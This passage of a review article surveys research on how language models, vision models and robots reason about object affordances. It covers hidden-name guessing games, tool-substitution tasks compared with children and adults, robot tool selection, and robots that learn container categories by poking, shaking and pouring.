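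A separate set of questions about 53 of the robot scenes comes closer to testing affordances in a particular setting. In one scene a plate is upside down, and the question is whether food can go on it. In others a pen stand is inverted, or a marker still has its cap on. A model that relies on the plate's usual function will answer yes, although an upside-down plate can't hold food properly. The best score was 24.5%, and most models scored below 10%. The correct answer was "no" every time, so the models must usually have approved the action or given a reason that didn't match the expected one. This is better evidence of a real weakness than the lists of uses, at least for models of that period.

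### When the name is hidden

PAC Bench supplies the object's name, and A4Bench shows a picture from which a model can often work it out. Either way, a model may just recall what such objects are for. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AFFORDANCE20Q*, tried to prevent this with a text-only version of the game Twenty Questions:

1. The experimenters choose an object, such as a knife, and don't reveal it.
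2. They show the model eight affordances. The object has one of them, in this case piercing things.
3. The model asks yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface. A second model rejects any other kind of question and answers the rest from a list of the object's properties.
4. The model has to pick the right affordance within 20 questions.

Jiang and colleagues left out uses that depend on context, such as being a gift, and uses that depend on a hidden mechanism, such as a microwave's heating. So the game tests affordances that follow from an object's physical structure, not established functions like that of a postbox.

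| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| People | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 15 models | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.5% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% |
| A program that always asks the same 20 questions | 24.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% |

Gemini's chance-corrected score is 0.65, about two thirds of the way from guessing to human performance. The human figure is approximate because only five people played, each on a subset of the games.

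On 295 of the games, Jiang and colleagues also gave models the object's name and asked them to choose the affordance straight away. Scores rose to between 54.6% and 75.6%. This is good evidence that recall helps a great deal when a benchmark gives the name, but recall may not explain the whole increase. When the name is hidden, a model also has to ask useful questions, and the models learned almost nothing more after about the fifth question. A program that always asked the question that would best narrow down the eight options won 51.2% of the games, more than any of the models won with the name hidden. An experimenter could remove the need to ask good questions by giving the model the full list of properties without the name.

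After games they had won, four of the models tried to name the object and failed more than 90% of the time. So they mostly chose affordances from the object's properties, without first identifying it.

The models did best when the answer depended on a single property. Their overall success rate was 55% for conducting heat, which usually just requires metal. It was 11% for hanging from above, which requires a hook, ring or strap, and 4% for sinking in water, which depends on the material and on whether the object is hollow. Holding a drink also depends on several properties.

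Jiang and colleagues also tried something close to conflict items. In 30 games, they changed the object's properties, for example by making a bladed tool soft and flexible, so that its usual affordance was wrong but still on the list of options. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 15 of these games, compared with 13 of the original versions, and never chose the usual affordance. GPT-5 dropped from 13 wins to 9 and chose it twice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped from 11 to 9 and chose it five times.

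Thirty games are too few to rank the models, and they were a weak test of whether models wrongly assume that an object has its usual use. A model that hasn't been told that an object is a knife has little reason to assume that it cuts. A wax mug makes the mistake more likely because it looks like a mug. A harder version of the game would say that the object is a knife with a soft rubber blade.

These are the most recent scores for stated affordances among the three benchmarks, but most of the models tested are old. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have both had several successors, so current models may well do better. Pictures don't necessarily make the task easier. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that models often fail to base new uses for tools on visible details.

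### Finding the part to use

A robot that can identify a mug as something to drink from still has to find the handle and the rim. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* that this takes two kinds of knowledge. Geometry covers an object's parts and their shapes, and interaction covers where a person would touch the object to carry out a given action. The researchers looked for each kind in existing vision models.

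To test geometry, the study used linear probes to predict which parts of a tool served each of seven affordances, such as cutting or containing. Models that represented three-dimensional shape better also did better on this task. The DINO models, which learn from images without labels or captions, did best, and their internal activity separated handles, blades and rims. CLIP, which learns from captioned images, mostly represented an object's category. Adding estimates of depth and of the direction each surface faced improved CLIP's results considerably but hardly changed DINOv2's.

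Zhang and colleagues compared DINO's embedding of a small patch on a mug's handle with its embeddings of other ring-shaped parts. When the picture showed little more than the rings, all of them matched the patch, whatever their colour or material. When it showed the whole objects, rings that were not part of a cup matched much less. DINO's embedding of a part therefore reflects both the part's shape and the object it belongs to. This could help a robot find the handle of a mug, but it could also make a graspable ring on some other object harder to recognise.

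To study interaction, the researchers used Flux Kontext, an image-editing model. They asked it, for example, to add a hand holding a knife, and recorded which areas of the picture it linked most strongly to the verb. These were usually the places a person would touch. The areas were roughly right even when the model failed to draw the hand. The model presumably learned this from many images of people using things.

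They then combined the two models without any further training:

1. DINOv3 divides the object into parts.
2. Flux Kontext produces a map of the areas it links to the verb.
3. A program selects the part that best fits the map and merges the two.

They compared the result with maps of where each action applies, using an error measure on which zero is perfect. The verb map alone had an error of 1.83, and the combination had an error of 1.49. LOCATE, an earlier system trained on pictures of people using objects, had an error of 1.41. Two models that were not trained to find affordances therefore came close to a system built to find them.

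Zhang and colleagues test whether a model can find where an action applies, and every test picture has such a place. This test is too narrow to support their conclusion that a model truly understands affordances when it represents both geometry and interaction. A model could correctly mark the mug-shaped candle's handle for holding and its rim-like edge for drinking without representing that the candle is solid wax.

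Systems trained specifically to find usable parts have improved quickly. *AFUN* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) takes a picture with depth information and an instruction, and marks the part to use. Its average overlap with the correct area was 69.3 out of 100, compared with 45.4 for the best earlier system. AFUN connects a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to a model that outlines objects. The developers left both models unchanged and trained only the connection between them, using a large set of labelled examples. Much of the necessary information was therefore probably already in the two models, although the training may have supplied some of it.

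## Choosing a substitute when the usual tool is missing

Suppose someone wants to draw a circle but has no compass, only a ruler, a teapot with a round base and a stove. They can trace the base of the teapot, even though teapots have nothing to do with geometry. A ruler is often kept with a compass, but it only helps with straight lines.

| Object | Associated with a compass | Helps to draw a circle |
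|---|---|---|
| Ruler | yes | no |
| Round-bottomed teapot | no | yes |
| Stove | no | no |

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) use this example in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. It is a conflict item because appearance and co-occurrence both favor the wrong answer, the ruler. The words "ruler" and "compass" occur in the same sentences, and the two objects appear in the same photographs, so a model that relied on either kind of association would pick the ruler. The teapot and the compass share little except that both can keep a pencil at a fixed distance from a central point. To choose the teapot, a system has to connect the goal with the object's shape, and knowing that teapots are for tea does not help. Substitution therefore tests knowledge of affordances more than knowledge of established functions.

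### Drying feet with a shirt

Psychologists first used such substitutes to test theories of word meaning. *Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (Glenberg and Robertson, 2000) examined two theories in which a word's meaning comes from its pattern of use in text. One was Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), which is related to the counting method in Kennington's example. LSA counts how often each of about 60,000 words occurs in each of 30,473 encyclopedia articles, then compresses the counts into a few hundred numbers per word.

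In one scenario, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel, depending on the version. By the measure of latent semantic analysis (LSA), the shirt and the glasses were equally unrelated to the rest of the story, but people found the shirt far more sensible. People also easily saw that a newspaper can protect someone's face from the wind and a matchbook can't.

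Glenberg and Robertson chose scenarios in which LSA showed no difference between the possible and the impossible object, so it was bound to fail on them. Their experiments established that such scenarios exist and that people find them easy. Burgess (2000), who had helped develop the other theory, replied in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models*. *High-Dimensional Memory Models*, a talk abstract, defends models of this type as a first approximation to one that includes bodily experience.

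Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with newer language models in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*. They used 18 of the original scenarios and three models: BERT, RoBERTa and the much larger GPT-3. Their main measure was surprisal, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | surrounding text)

If a model gives "shirt" a probability of 1/8 and "glasses" a probability of 1/64, their surprisals are 3 and 6 bits. Only GPT-3's surprisal was reliably higher for the impossible objects than for the possible ones. GPT-3 had learned from text alone, so this was already evidence that text contains some information about uses that few people have described.

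But the model did not account for people's judgements. Jones and colleagues asked students to rate how sensible each scenario was, and analysed 123 students' answers. Whether the object could do the job explained 34% of the variation in ratings, while GPT-3's surprisal explained 13%. People also rated the towel as more sensible than the shirt, a difference GPT-3 didn't reliably show.

The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-3, because surprisal measures how likely a piece of text is, and a person who wrote down the first word that came to mind might also do badly. To explain the gap, Jones and colleagues considered whether GPT-3 lacks bodily experience, innate concepts, a capacity for deliberate reasoning, or somewhere to hold intermediate steps. Researchers can partly test the last two explanations with later models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer.

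### Children, adults and GPT-4

Yiu and colleagues turned the problem into a choice among three objects. For comparison, they also asked which of the same objects would "go best" with the missing tool. For the compass, the right answer to that question is the ruler.

They expected language models to do well on the association question and worse on substitution. They see such models as a cultural technology, like writing or print, that passes on what people already know. Finding a new use for an object requires going beyond that knowledge, which children can do because they learn by acting on the world.

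The last column of the table is the chance-corrected score on substitution, with the adults as the human standard and 33.3% as chance.

| | Association | Substitution | Corrected substitution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 adults | 84.9% | 95.7% | 1 |
| 42 children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% | 0.41 |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% | 0.40 |
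| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% | 0.20 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% | −0.39 |

Text-davinci-003 scored far below chance, so it was probably following association straight to the ruler.

GPT-4's result is harder to interpret. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough to discover new uses for tools. But GPT-4 scored only 9.3 points below the children, who scored 10.5 points below the adults, and the children's gap isn't taken as evidence that they can't discover new uses. The children also did slightly worse on substitution than on association, as all the models did, and only the adults did better on substitution.

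In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, Yiu and colleagues also asked an image generator, DALL-E 2, to draw people solving such problems. It drew people using the usual tools reasonably well but couldn't show them using unusual ones for the task. This failure may reflect the 2022 model's limited drawing ability more than a lack of knowledge about tools.

### Twenty new tasks

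Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new problems with harder choices. Each had four options: one object that would work, two that people associate with the missing tool, and one irrelevant object. In one, the goal is to carry water without a glass, and the options are a swimming cap, a plate, a fork and some rubber bands. In others, a table tennis racket replaces a spade, a baseball bat replaces a rolling pin, and a wig replaces a broom.

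One hundred people in the United Kingdom answered all 20 questions and averaged 85.8% correct. GPT-3.5 scored 47 points lower. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points lower than people when the researchers told it to reply with only the object's name. When they told it to assess each object separately before choosing, it scored 85%, about the same as people.

That comparison mixes two changes, since the first instruction also stopped the model from writing any reasoning. In a second experiment, with 296 people, Gjerde and colleagues let every model answer at any length and compared this with the step-by-step instruction. They also added two harder versions of the test. One had nine options, with four associated objects and four irrelevant ones. The other showed the original four options as pictures.

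| | Four options in words | Nine options in words | Four options in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 11% | 25% |
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 86.0% | – | 83.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | 81.0% | – | 59.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 32.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% | – |

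The step-by-step instruction raised GPT-4o's score by about five points, much less than in the first experiment, so much of the earlier gain probably came from letting the model write more than one word. Reasoning in writing still helped, which supports the idea that some of GPT-3's shortfall came from a lack of deliberation.

People and models all did worse with nine options than with four. Scores fell by about 9 points for people and about 10 each for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. After correcting for chance, the gap between these two models and people stayed about the same. GPT-4o's corrected score was 0.89 with four options and 0.88 with nine, and Claude 3.5's was 0.80 with both. If either model had been choosing mainly by association, the two extra associated objects should have lowered its score more than people's. They did lower Claude 3's corrected score, from 0.41 to 0.31.

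Using pictures did not reliably change the scores of people or GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5's score fell by 28 points. The scores don't show whether it failed to recognise the objects or recognised them but failed to apply knowledge about them. The picture version is the closest to a robot's situation, because a robot has a camera image and usually no list of object names.

Even people got more than a tenth of the answers wrong, and some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. For example, when someone has no hat to keep their ears warm, the intended substitute is an audio headset. Holding winter gloves over their ears would also work, but that answer counts as an error.

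### Where the models went wrong

The written answers show how the older and newer models differed. GPT-3.5 chose the swimming cap in only 10% of its step-by-step answers. It often mentioned that the cap was waterproof, then rejected it because swimming caps are for keeping water out. GPT-4o chose it every time, noting that the cap would hold water if turned upside down. With the wig, GPT-3.5 scored 0% and GPT-4o 100%. GPT-4o compared the hair to bristles, while GPT-3.5 wrote that a wig is not a cleaning tool, much as people with functional fixedness overlook an unusual use.

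Claude 3 chose a saucepan lid to take a hot cake out of the oven in 14 of 15 answers, usually with the explanation that it would give a good grip. Claude 3.5 always chose a beach towel, and in 14 of 15 answers it suggested folding the towel first.

Both GPT models failed at one task, choosing a tool to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. Most people (80%) chose a ruler. The models mostly chose a peeler, and their explanation was that a ruler wasn't sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that someone may need to have handled such objects to know that a thin, hard edge will go through a soft vegetable.

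So GPT-4o differed from people in a way that its average doesn't show. If it got the cucumber wrong every time, it must have averaged about 89% on the other 19 tasks, slightly more than people did. Gjerde and colleagues compared only average accuracy, so a measure of error consistency would have been useful.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are long out of date. Each improved a lot on its predecessor, so it is better to treat their scores as a minimum for current models than as an estimate.

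### Could the models have remembered the answers?

Kennington attributes language models' knowledge of affordances mostly to texts that describe them. On this view, GPT-4o chooses a saucepan to hammer a nail because someone once used one that way and wrote about it. People like writing about improvised tools, so this objection is serious.

Gjerde and colleagues reply that they wrote the tasks themselves, so the models could not have memorised them, and that association favours the wrong objects. They add that the weaker models didn't lack facts. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 usually named the relevant properties but failed to notice that the unusual object had them. Better memory alone would not obviously fix this.

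They also concede that the general pattern of using a familiar object for an unfamiliar purpose must be common in training data, and that nobody can check whether each specific use appears there, because the companies keep the data private. They accept that the models' explanations are imperfect evidence too, because a written reason may not be what led to the choice.

Even a newly written question can have a familiar answer. People take things out of ovens with folded towels every day, and a shoelace is an obvious bookmark, so correct answers on these tasks are poor evidence against recall. The swimming cap and wig tasks are much better evidence, since few people can have carried water in a swimming cap or swept a floor with a wig, and GPT-4o got both right every time. Scoring common and rare substitutes separately would help, as with ordinary and conflict items.

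Recall and inference may also be less distinct than the objection implies. Jones and colleagues discuss a scenario in which someone presses the wrinkles out of a skirt with a warm thermos flask. A model's training data is unlikely to describe this, but it may include the facts that irons work by heat and pressure, and that flasks are hard and can be warm. If the model combines these facts, it has extended what it learned to a new case, which is what having a functional concept requires here. The game of Twenty Questions in which models chose affordances for unnamed objects also suggests that they can infer uses from an object's properties. Recall of whole described uses probably explains some of GPT-4o's score, but it doesn't explain all of it well.

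### Choosing a tool for a robot

A substitute tool has to work for the particular robot using it. In an early demonstration of tool substitution, RT-2's developers asked it which object could serve as an improvised hammer, and it picked up a rock. The result was impressive in 2023, but people have long used rocks as hammers, so recall could easily explain the choice.

Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*. A robot arm had already learned to pull a distant puck closer with a toy hockey stick. The researchers replaced the stick with a choice of two crowbars, a selfie stick, a walking cane, a shepherd's cane, a yoga stick and a curtain rod. In a second task, the arm had to scoop sweets out of a bowl without its usual wooden spoon. In a third, a four-legged robot had to choose an object to step on to reach a high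 shelf, and the object had to fit between two obstacles.

Their method asks what would have happened if the usual tool had been different:

1. ChatGPT-5.2 receives a picture of the task with the usual tool and suggests features that might matter, such as the length of the shaft.
2. A program makes altered three-dimensional copies of the tool, changing one feature at a time.
3. A simulated robot tries the task with each copy. This shows which features affect success, and over what range the tool still works.
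4. For each new object, the program reshapes the copy until it resembles the object, then checks whether its features fall within the working ranges.

For pulling, the shaft's length, thickness and angle to the blade mattered, as did the blade's length and the weight. The blade's width and thickness hardly mattered.

Each method then ranked the candidates. If two of them worked on the robot, the score was the share of those two that the method ranked in its top two.

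| Method | Pulling | Scooping | Reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials with altered tools | 90% | 40% | 67% |
| Simulated trials with exact models of the candidates | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| CoTDet, a vision model that picks objects for tasks | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| DINOv3, by visual similarity | 50% | 0% | – |
| ChatGPT-5.2, from a photograph | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, with the objects' dimensions as well | 15% | 0% | 0% |

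ChatGPT-5.2 did worse than chance. The scores are only possible if two of the seven pulling tools and three of the eight platforms worked, so a random ranking would have averaged 29% for pulling tools and 38% for platforms. But all ten runs used the same objects, so one wrong idea repeated in every run is enough to produce a score of zero.

ChatGPT-5.2's role inside the winning method suggests that the model has some idea of what makes a good tool. Its task there was to identify which features matter, and Akbulut and colleagues found that it missed only about 4% of them. It seems to have been able to identify what a pulling tool needs, but not to judge whether a given stick had enough of it for this arm.

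Akbulut and colleagues report that methods based on images tended to rank the crowbars too highly. A crowbar is long and has a hook, and a person could pull a puck with one, but it was too heavy for the robot. The request included the robot's name but not how much it could lift. A person given the same photograph and request might well choose a crowbar too. Nobody tested this, because the 22 people in the study only picked important features from a list that ChatGPT-5.2 had written. The low scores therefore show that the model misjudged affordances for particular robots, but not that its concepts differ from people's.

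The method scored 40% on scooping, which shows that simulation also has limits. The simulation was wrong about a toy shoe because the real one was soft, and about a metal spoon because of how its weight was distributed.

### Which tool, and which part of it

Deng, Liu and Hsu (2026), in *GROW²*, used GPT-5.2 to make the choice itself, with better results. The model lists the objects in a scene and the parts of each, such as a rim or a handle. It then picks a tool, the part to hold, the part that will act on the target, and the part of the target that the tool should touch. Other programs find those parts in three dimensions and plan the movement. If there is no knife, for example, the robot might cut a cake with the edge of a plate. A dustpan has a similar edge and would presumably cut just as well, but Deng and colleagues want the robot to prefer the plate. The right choice here therefore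 depends on what people find acceptable as well as on shape.

They tested the system in 100 simulated scenes, with 20 each for pounding, cutting, lifting, sweeping and pouring.

| Method | Who chooses the tool | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GROW² | GPT-5.2 | 86.7% |
| GROW² without the three-dimensional step | GPT-5.2 | 62.7% |
| UAD | the researchers | 47.0% |
| GEAL | the researchers | 42.0% |
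| SD-DINO | similarity to a usual tool | 36.0% |
| MOKA | a vision-language model | 33.0% |
| DINOv3 | similarity to a usual tool | 21.0% |

UAD and GEAL were given the correct tool in every scene and still failed more than half the time, because they often couldn't find the right part of it. Like GROW², MOKA used a vision-language model to choose the tool, so most of the gap between their results probably also comes from finding the right part. The table is better evidence about how well these systems locate a blade or a rim than about how well they choose a substitute.

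Still, GPT-5.2 must have chosen a workable tool in at least 86.7% of the scenes, which looks inconsistent with its near-zero scores in the other study. The difference is probably due to the tools on offer. Deng and colleagues drew three to five candidates at random from a varied collection, so the wrong ones were often quite unsuitable, and some scenes may have contained an ordinary tool for the job. Akbulut and colleagues offered seven long objects that differed in weight, length and angle. GPT-5.2 can apparently tell that a plate cuts better than a sponge, but not which sticks a particular arm could pull with.

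Even in the easier setting, errors in choosing the tool or part caused more failures than errors at any other stage in 50 trials on a real robot arm.

### Does a functional concept need a body?

Glenberg and Robertson used Erik's shirt to support a theory of how people understand sentences. A reader first connects each phrase to an object or a mental image of it, then works out what the object affords, then checks whether these affordances fit together into an action that someone could carry out. Many people have since drawn a conclusion about machines from the same reasoning. In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

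1. To understand a new use of an object, one has to work out what the object affords.
2. What an object affords depends on the body that will use it.
3. Statistics about words only relate symbols to other symbols, so they can't supply facts about objects and bodies.
4. So a system that learns from text can't tell possible new uses from impossible ones.
5. People can tell them apart easily, so their concepts must draw on perception and action.
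6. So a system without a body can't have the functional concepts that people have.

The substitution studies support the claim that new uses require affordances. Association alone leads to the ruler, as text-davinci-003 showed.

Affordances depend on a body, as the crowbar that was too heavy for the robot arm shows, but it is possible to judge what an object affords a body without having that body. Glenberg and Robertson point out that a chair affords sitting to people but not to elephants, and human readers can judge both cases. Akbulut and colleagues' system used simulated trials to find out which candidates suited its robots before the real robots had touched any of them.

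To support their claim about symbols, Glenberg and Robertson adapt a thought experiment from the philosopher Stevan Harnad. A traveller lands in a foreign country with only a dictionary in the local language. Each word on a sign leads to a definition full of other unknown words, so the traveller can never learn what the sign means by looking words up. The argument is persuasive for a dictionary but less so for everything people write, because people also report what happened when somebody dried, cut or dropped something, and these reports contain some of what the writers learned through having bodies.

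Developers can also combine word statistics with other data. Jones and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Brendan Johns and Michael Jones added perceptual features that people had listed. For scenarios like Erik's, the combined model ranked the objects as people did, with the towel first, the shirt second and the glasses last. Glenberg and Robertson had earlier objected to a proposal to add pictures to LSA, because nobody had done it and someone would first have to work out which pictures showed what. Captioned images from the web have since largely solved these problems.

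The argument fails in predicting that such systems can't recognise possible new uses. GPT-3 could do so to some extent after training on text alone. GPT-4o did about as well as people on the 20 tasks, but its training included images, so its result is weaker evidence about learning from text alone. A defender of the argument could answer that choosing the swimming cap is not the same as understanding it. That may be right, but then no substitution test could support the argument either, including the one with the shirt.

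The claim about people is more defensible. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), a workshop report, describes Glenberg's hypothesis that people simulate what they would see and do with an object. In Gjerde and colleagues' first experiment, 65% of people said they had visualised the problem, 23% that they had reasoned about properties, and 12% that they had relied on intuition. People aren't always good at reporting how they think, but a machine's success with another method isn't evidence against their reports. It shows only that how people solve the problem doesn't determine how a machine must solve it.

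Some affordances may still be hard to learn without data from physical contact. The ruler and cucumber examples are consistent with this, as are ChatGPT-5.2's trouble with sticks and the finding that language models matched people's ratings worst on features related to movement. But the cucumber is only one example, and ChatGPT-5.2 may have had trouble with sticks because it lacked information about the robot. A direct test would train the same model twice, with and without records of force and contact, and compare the two versions on substitutes whose success depends on weight, stiffness or friction.

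## Categories that robots learn from their own actions

A robot that learns by acting on objects can group those that respond alike, without any text. A person chooses the robot's actions, such as pushing and shaking, but doesn't tell it what the objects are for. If a category such as "container" emerges, it must therefore have come from the robot's trials with the objects.

### Learning from object, action and effect

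Robots that learn by exploring usually record an object, an action and an effect in each trial, according to *Invariant Feature Mappings for Generalizing Affordance Understanding Using Regularized Metric Learning* (Hjelm, Ek and colleagues, 2019). Most such work uses simple actions, because their outcomes are easy to measure.

Suppose that a robot can do four things to the mug, the can, the candle and the brick:

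| Object | Push from the side | Poke from above | Drop a small block on top, then shake | Turn over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic mug | slides | finger goes in | rattle | block falls out |
| Empty tin can | slides | finger goes in | rattle | block falls out |
| Mug-shaped candle | slides | finger stops at the wax | silence | nothing |
| Brick | slides | finger stops at the top | silence | nothing |

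The mug and the can have identical rows, and so do the candle and the brick. Real trials are messier, because the block sometimes misses the mug, so the robot has to compare how often each effect occurs. Two objects x and y belong together if, for every action a that the robot can perform,

P(effect | x, a) ≈ P(effect | y, a)

The resulting categories depend on the list of actions. A robot that could only push would put all four objects in one group, and a robot that could hold a lit match to them would separate the candle from the brick. If the probabilities had to be exactly equal, a new action could split a group but never join two groups. A robot with many actions and good sensors would therefore end up with many tiny categories unless it could ignore some differences. People ignore many differences when they categorize objects. For example, they call both a wicker basket and a steel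 bucket containers, even though the two sound very different when something drops into them.

### Separating containers from non-containers

Researchers at Iowa State University tested this approach on containers. *Learning to Detect Containers with Human Assistance* (2009) describes their first experiment, in which a robot arm dropped a toy block over one of ten infant toys and then moved the toy while a camera tracked both. Five of the toys were containers. Over 1,000 trials, a program sorted the movements into "together" and "separately", and agreed with people's labels 97% of the time. When it grouped the toys by how often the block had moved with them, it completely separated the containers from the non-containers.

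*How to Separate Containers From Non-Containers?* (Griffith, Sinapov and colleagues, 2010) repeated the test with sound alone and a larger set of objects, including buckets, baskets and a flower pot. *A Behavior–Grounded Approach to Forming Object Categories* (Griffith, Sinapov and colleagues, 2011) added the camera data from the same trials. The ten non-containers were the ten containers turned upside down, so a program could not have separated the two groups by colour, size or material.

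The robot performed six actions in each trial and ran 100 trials per object, for a total of 12,000 actions. For each action, the program grouped the objects once by sound and once by movement. The table shows how many of the 20 objects ended up in the wrong group.

| Action | Sound | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a block over the object | 1 | 8 |
| Grasp the object | no separation | 4 |
| Move it | no separation | 3 |
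| Shake it | 4 | 2 |
| Flip it over | 0 | 2 |
| Drop it | no useful groups | no useful groups |

Flipping worked best because a block inside a container fell out and hit the table. Dropping the block separated hard containers from soft ones because wicker and foam muffled the sound.

The program then searched for a single grouping that shared as much information as possible with all twelve. The result had two groups and only one misplaced object. Griffith and colleagues scored it by information gain, which measures how much knowing an object's group reduces uncertainty about its human label. With ten objects of each kind, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. If one object is in the wrong group, the groups contain 9 and 11 objects, and only the larger one is mixed:

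gain = 1 − (11/20) × 0.44 ≈ 0.76

The reported score of about 0.75 therefore sounds worse than it is. The robot reached it after only ten trials with each object.

Some of the mistakes in the separate groupings are also debatable. One upturned metal object had a lip about two centimetres high, and the block sometimes came to rest on top and moved with it. Humans labelled it a "non-container", but it could carry this block when this robot moved it.

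The bigger reservation is that, although the robot discovered the category without labels, people had picked actions that would reveal it. Every trial began with a loose block above the object, so much of what could vary afterwards was whether the block was inside. Griffith and colleagues attribute the result to containment, which they say was what the objects had most in common. But if the robot had only squeezed and weighed the same objects, the program might well have found categories of soft things and heavy things instead.

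In a later experiment, *Object Categorization in the Sink* (Griffith, Sukhoy and colleagues, 2012), a robot held 15 cups and mugs under a running tap, both upright and upside down. Sound separated the objects mainly by size, and the forces on the arm's joints separated them mainly by weight. Combining the two produced four groups, two of containers and two of non-containers. When the researchers allowed only two groups, containers and non-containers separated perfectly in nine out of ten runs, each with the data in a different order.

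Griffith and colleagues note that a robot may have to pour water into an object such as a colander before it can tell whether the object is a cup. The robot in the earlier experiments, which used a toy block, would presumably have grouped a colander with the buckets, while the robot at the sink would have grouped it with the upturned mugs. Both groupings would be correct for the material used, because a colander holds a block but not water.

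### From touching to looking

A household robot can't shake every new object a hundred times. After the 12,000 actions, the Iowa robot used the two groups it had formed as labels and learned to recognise them in depth images, which record the distance to each point on an object. It then labelled 29 of 30 new objects correctly without touching them, getting only a mixing bowl wrong.

At this stage the robot was again sorting by appearance, though its experience had determined which features it looked for. A depth image would probably show that the candle's wax comes up to the rim, but at only 30 pixels wide it would be much less likely to show the holes in a colander. The new objects were again containers and the same containers upside down, so the test had few if any conflict items.

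Infants also learn about containers partly by looking. According to evidence collected in Griffith's thesis, at two and a half months they expect an object inside a container to move with it, and by six months they can recognise new objects as containers, but they begin putting things into containers only at about nine months. The thesis also mentions a robot that learned about containers while a person moved the objects. So a learner needs information about what actions do to objects, but someone else can perform the actions. This weakens the argument that a learner needs its own body to acquire functional concepts.

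The robots' category also captured much less than a toddler's. Infants begin to understand at about 18 months that only an open container can hold liquid, and at about 20 months they begin to consider whether it has a bottom.

### Four categories from three pokes

Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues (2020), in *DeepSym*, built a network that forms categories while it learns to predict effects:

1. One part of the network receives a depth image of an object from above and reduces it to two digits, each 0 or 1. This allows four possible codes.
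2. Another part receives the code and an action, and predicts how far the object will move and how the force on the robot's wrist will change.
3. Training adjusts both parts until the predictions are as accurate as possible.

The predicting part never receives the image, so the code has to contain whatever matters about the object for these actions. Codes longer than two digits brought no significant improvement.

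A simulated robot arm poked five kinds of object, each in ten sizes, from the front, the side and above. As a control, the researchers trained a similar network to reproduce the depth image instead of predicting effects. The last column gives the share of each kind that the control put in one particular category.

| Object | DeepSym's category, as the researchers interpret it | Share placed there | Share in the control's main category |
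|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | rolls in all directions | 99.9% | 60.6% |
| Cylinder on its side | rolls in one direction | 93.0% | 44.7% |
| Cup | can be pushed, and things fit inside | 100% | 86.5% |
| Cube | can be pushed | 99.9% | 37.4% |
| Upright cylinder | can be pushed | 99.9% | 44.0% |

Cubes and upright cylinders look different from above, but they respond the same way to all three pokes, so they share a category. In the control, every kind of object fell most often into the same category, which made the categories nearly useless for prediction.

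Ahmetoglu and colleagues conclude that categories should come from interaction and not from passive observation. However, their control is a weak comparison, because two digits can describe very little of a picture and the network may have used them for size or position. A larger image model could easily tell a sphere from a cube. DeepSym sorts a new object from its image alone, so the image must contain the necessary information, and the network learned from the pokes which parts of the image to use.

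At first, DeepSym did not distinguish objects by size, because large and small cubes slide the same way. When the researchers added an action, placing one object on another, the network formed a new distinction based mostly on whether the lower object was a cup wide enough for the upper one to drop into. This is good evidence that the categories depend on which actions the robot performs.

The categories were also useful for planning. In 20 randomly chosen tower-building problems, a planning program that used them found a plan 95% of the time, and the robot carried it out successfully 70% of the time. For a version that formed its categories only after training, the figures were 25% and 15%. However, the researchers had to add some rules by hand, such as rules for counting the height of a tower.

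### Filling an object in simulation

A robot can also test an action without performing it. Wu and Chirikjian (2020), in *Can I Pour into It?*, had a robot judge whether unfamiliar objects were open containers:

1. The robot scans the object from 24 positions and builds a three-dimensional model.
2. A simulation drops particles the size of M&M's sweets over the model.
3. The simulation tilts the object by three degrees each way and jolts it sideways.
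4. The program divides the number of particles still inside by the number it dropped. If the result is above zero, the object counts as an open container.

Five people looked at each object and said whether it could contain M&M's and whether they could pour M&M's into it. The method agreed with the majority on 125 of 130 objects (96.15%). In all five errors, it accepted an object that most people had rejected. Some of these objects had small dents that existed only in the scan, and others, such as a spoon, had real hollows. Two of the five people had also accepted the spoon, so accepting it was not clearly a mistake. Every container kept a larger share of the particles than any non-container, so a slightly stricter threshold would have removed all the errors, but the researchers had set the threshold in advance using 11 other objects.

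The simulation and AffordanceNet, an image-recognition network trained on 8,835 photographs, both scored 100% on the 51 test objects of kinds the network had learned, so appearance was enough for sorting familiar objects. When the robot poured into the 23 containers in this set, it filled all of them without spilling using the simulation, and 19 using the network. The simulation could also handle objects that the network had no category for, such as a candlestick with a hollow that holds sweets.

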